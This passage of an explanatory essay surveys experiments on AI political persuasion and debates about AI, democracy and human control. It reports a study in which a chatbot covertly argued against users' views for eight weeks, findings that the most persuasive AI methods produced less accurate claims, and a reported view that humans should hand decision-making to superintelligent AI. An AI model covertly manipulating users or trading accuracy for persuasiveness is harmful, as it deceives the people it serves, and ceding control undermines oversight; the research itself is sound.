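The evidence on persuasion is much better, because researchers can test it on volunteers. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with a model, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The most persuasive version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points compared with a control group. A month after one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of its effect remained.

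Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, but other changes mattered more. An earlier version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, moved opinions by only 8.6 points. Using a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9. Anyone with modest equipment can run a model of that size, so a campaign would not need access to the largest systems.

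Giving the models personal information about the participants increased persuasion by less than half a point. Filling the conversation with factual claims increased it much more, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with ordinary campaigning in two experiments with 19,145 people in total. One question was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points on average, and a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The chatbots had more time to make their case, since the videos lasted a minute at most.

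In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people a better chance. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped to choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses. AI still did better than every group:

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
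|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Even the best individual fell 4 points short of the AI. In a separate test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

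By this measure AI has already passed the smartest-human threshold in written persuasion, but through speed and length rather than better ideas. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is close to Vinge's weak superhumanity, an ordinary mind running very fast. The result leaves open how AI would do against the same debaters in speech, which they have practiced more.

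In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied 14,779 people and found that conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so a campaign might gain more by using AI to get its supporters to act than by trying to persuade its opponents.

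All these studies recruited people to talk about politics or a cause. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 recruits four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used the normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

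The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, that corresponds to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. Only 60 per cent of the people in the secret campaign ever saw the policy mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy. If the campaign had no effect on the rest, those who did see it moved by about

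0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057

standard deviations, still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. So the campaign was weak partly because the subject rarely came up, but also because a passing remark persuades much less than a sustained argument.

A shift of one point could still decide a close election, because each voter who changes sides moves the margin by two votes. But the estimated effect on votes is uncertain enough that it could be zero, and opinions about a little-discussed policy are probably easier to change than the choice of a president. The experiment also lasted only eight weeks, so it can't show what would happen if people relied for years on one assistant to choose and summarise their news.

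The experiments suggest that AI can argue better than any person, but not that it can make people believe anything. Even in the contest with the debaters, just over half of the people who initially opposed the AI's position did not support it by the end. A superintelligence might find much stronger methods, but there is no evidence yet of what they would be. Cheap AI is already persuasive enough to matter wherever a campaign can get people to talk to it.

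### Forty years of change between elections

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate what a century of technological progress in a decade could do to politics by imagining that everything from 1925 to 2025 happened ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project would start in October 1926, and the bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

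Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban Missile Crisis, later wrote that the US government would probably have chosen a much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a tenfold acceleration in technology would matter because people would not also think and talk ten times as fast. It would be as if technology advanced at its normal pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

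At that speed, a government elected for four years would face forty years' worth of technological change before the next election. The European Union took about three years to pass its AI Act, and in that time it would face about thirty years' worth of change. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) adds that people may lose trust in democratic institutions that can't keep up.

Legislatures can move much faster in an emergency, as many did in March 2020 when they passed pandemic laws within days. But emergency laws usually give ministers more power and leave less time for scrutiny, so a decade of constant emergencies could make it easier for leaders to escape democratic control. AI could help lawmakers understand proposals and draft replies more quickly, but they would still need time to negotiate and find out what voters want.

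MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some decisions, such as an agreement to share power, can't wait for superintelligent advisers. Countries and companies may sign such an agreement while they don't know who will be ahead, but the eventual leader would have little reason to sign later. AI systems with only human-level research ability could bring about the accelerated decade, though an intelligence explosion would leave institutions even less time.

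### An overpowering state or a failing one

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that free societies occupy a "narrow corridor" between a state strong enough to crush them and a state too weak to protect anyone's rights. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses this idea to explain how AI could push a country out on either side, by making its government all-powerful or by leaving it unable to keep up. The paper sets the bar for AGI at the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks, which is above the level of a typical person.

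Their example of an overpowering state starts with human drivers, who often roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. The police usually ignore it. Tesla's self-driving software learnt the habit from them, and in 2022 the American road safety regulator had the company recall it. Software makes every such violation visible. If AI made people's violations equally visible, a government could enforce laws that were tolerable only because officials had used their judgement about when to apply them.

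Companies and individuals could use AI to hide money, invent identities or build financial structures that no regulator understands. Billions of AI agents could produce more activity than a government can follow, and citizens might turn to private organisations that serve them better. In an essay featured in the Journal of Democracy's *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, Danielle Allen and Glen Weyl warn of related dangers, that democracies could lose control of key state functions or that a few people could gain most of the political and economic power.

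Reducing one danger can increase the other. A tax office may need powerful AI to trace money that other AI has hidden, but the same system would let the government examine every citizen's finances. Bullock and colleagues recommend keeping people in charge of important decisions and using technology that shows officials only the information they need. These protections would help, provided officials can't turn them off.

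### Slow adoption, rival powers and better debate

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because organisations have to change how they work before they can use it well. Bullock and colleagues describe such a delay in a field test where a model flagged firms that existed only on paper. Inspectors confirmed that the firms were fake, but the tax department acted on the warnings slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for them.

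Slow adoption would give elections and courts time to respond. It would do less to prevent the gradual loss of influence, which Kulveit and colleagues expect even if AI improves slowly. It would also give little protection against a leader who wanted AI mainly for the police and army, because that leader could make them adopt it first. Genewein and colleagues think AI may bring a series of large changes in different areas rather than one step, in which case a country's security forces might change years before its tax office.

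Rival powers could keep one another in check. Bengio proposes a network of independent, non-profit laboratories in several democracies, funded largely by governments, to develop AI that can defend against dangerous systems. If one country lost its democracy or control of its AI, the others would have comparable technology. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists a less disruptive possibility, in which competitors soon catch up with whoever builds AGI first, AGI's effects arrive slowly, and governments cope.

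A fast transition makes a balance of power between countries harder to keep. If progress runs at three times its recent pace, a six-month lag puts a rival as far behind as an eighteen-month lag used to. Such a balance also doesn't protect citizens from their own government, and competition gives each country a reason to automate its army before the others do. To protect citizens at home, courts, opposition parties and the press would need access to good AI too.

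AI could also make democracy work better. Bullock and colleagues suggest that it could let millions of people take part in detailed consultations, because a government could use it to read and compare all their answers. They point to Community Notes on the social network X, which lets users add corrections to posts and favours notes that win support from people with different political views. Community Notes has succeeded at finding agreement, but the notes only add information, whereas passing a budget requires people to accept losses as well as agree on facts.

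A chatbot that can change minds with facts could help voters understand a subject, but the persuasion experiments found that more persuasive methods produced less accurate claims. Whether such a chatbot improves public debate therefore depends on who instructs it and whether anyone else can check its answers.

### Who decides whether to cross the threshold?

In October 2025 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, including Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is slightly above the smartest-human threshold.

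The demand for public support is unusual, because people have rarely had a say in whether a technology should exist. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute published at about the same time, 64 per cent said developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or should never build it. But the statement doesn't specify how to measure public support or in which countries. American voters can't consent on behalf of Indians or Brazilians, who would also be affected.

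Such a ban would cover only some of the dangers to democracy. It could stop one group from gaining exclusive access to far superior AI, and it might prevent the fastest kind of change. It would still allow automated police, persuasive chatbots and machines that replace most workers. It could also concentrate power if it left a few approved laboratories with the best systems, a danger Bengio himself raised about licensing in 2023. Because nobody can test a system before it exists, governments would have to stop development at a measurable point below the threshold, such as a limit on training compute.

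For now, companies make most of these decisions. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) criticises two essays by AI leaders, one of them by Amodei, for making their firms' authority seem natural. It says that in both essays "every acknowledged risk becomes a speed bump rather than a stop sign", and that neither mentions competitors, revenue or obligations to investors. Leaving out these commercial interests matters when judging who should be trusted to decide, though the essays could still be right about the technology.

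In November 2026, AI leaders publicly disagreed over whether humans should hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and OpenAI's Sam Altman both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

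Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours giving up human free will, Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is clear for a car but less so for a government. A minister might ask AI to draft one clause of a law, and a judge might ask it to summarise one case. Each is a task, but after thousands of them, AI could be doing most of the governing without anyone having decided that it should. Kulveit and colleagues imagine the same process, in which politicians still make the decisions but rely on AI to tell them what to pass, how to write it and what the law already says. It is more useful to check whether officials could still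 do the work and reject the AI's advice, if they had to, than whether a human signs the document.

No single country can decide whether the threshold is crossed, because a rival could cross it anyway. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

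The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. If both governments kept to it, some people in each army could still refuse an order, which is the protection that worked in Moscow in 1991. But that protection depends largely on how many people are involved and how much they are allowed to decide, because AI would still be under human control if one ruler personally commanded an army of machines.
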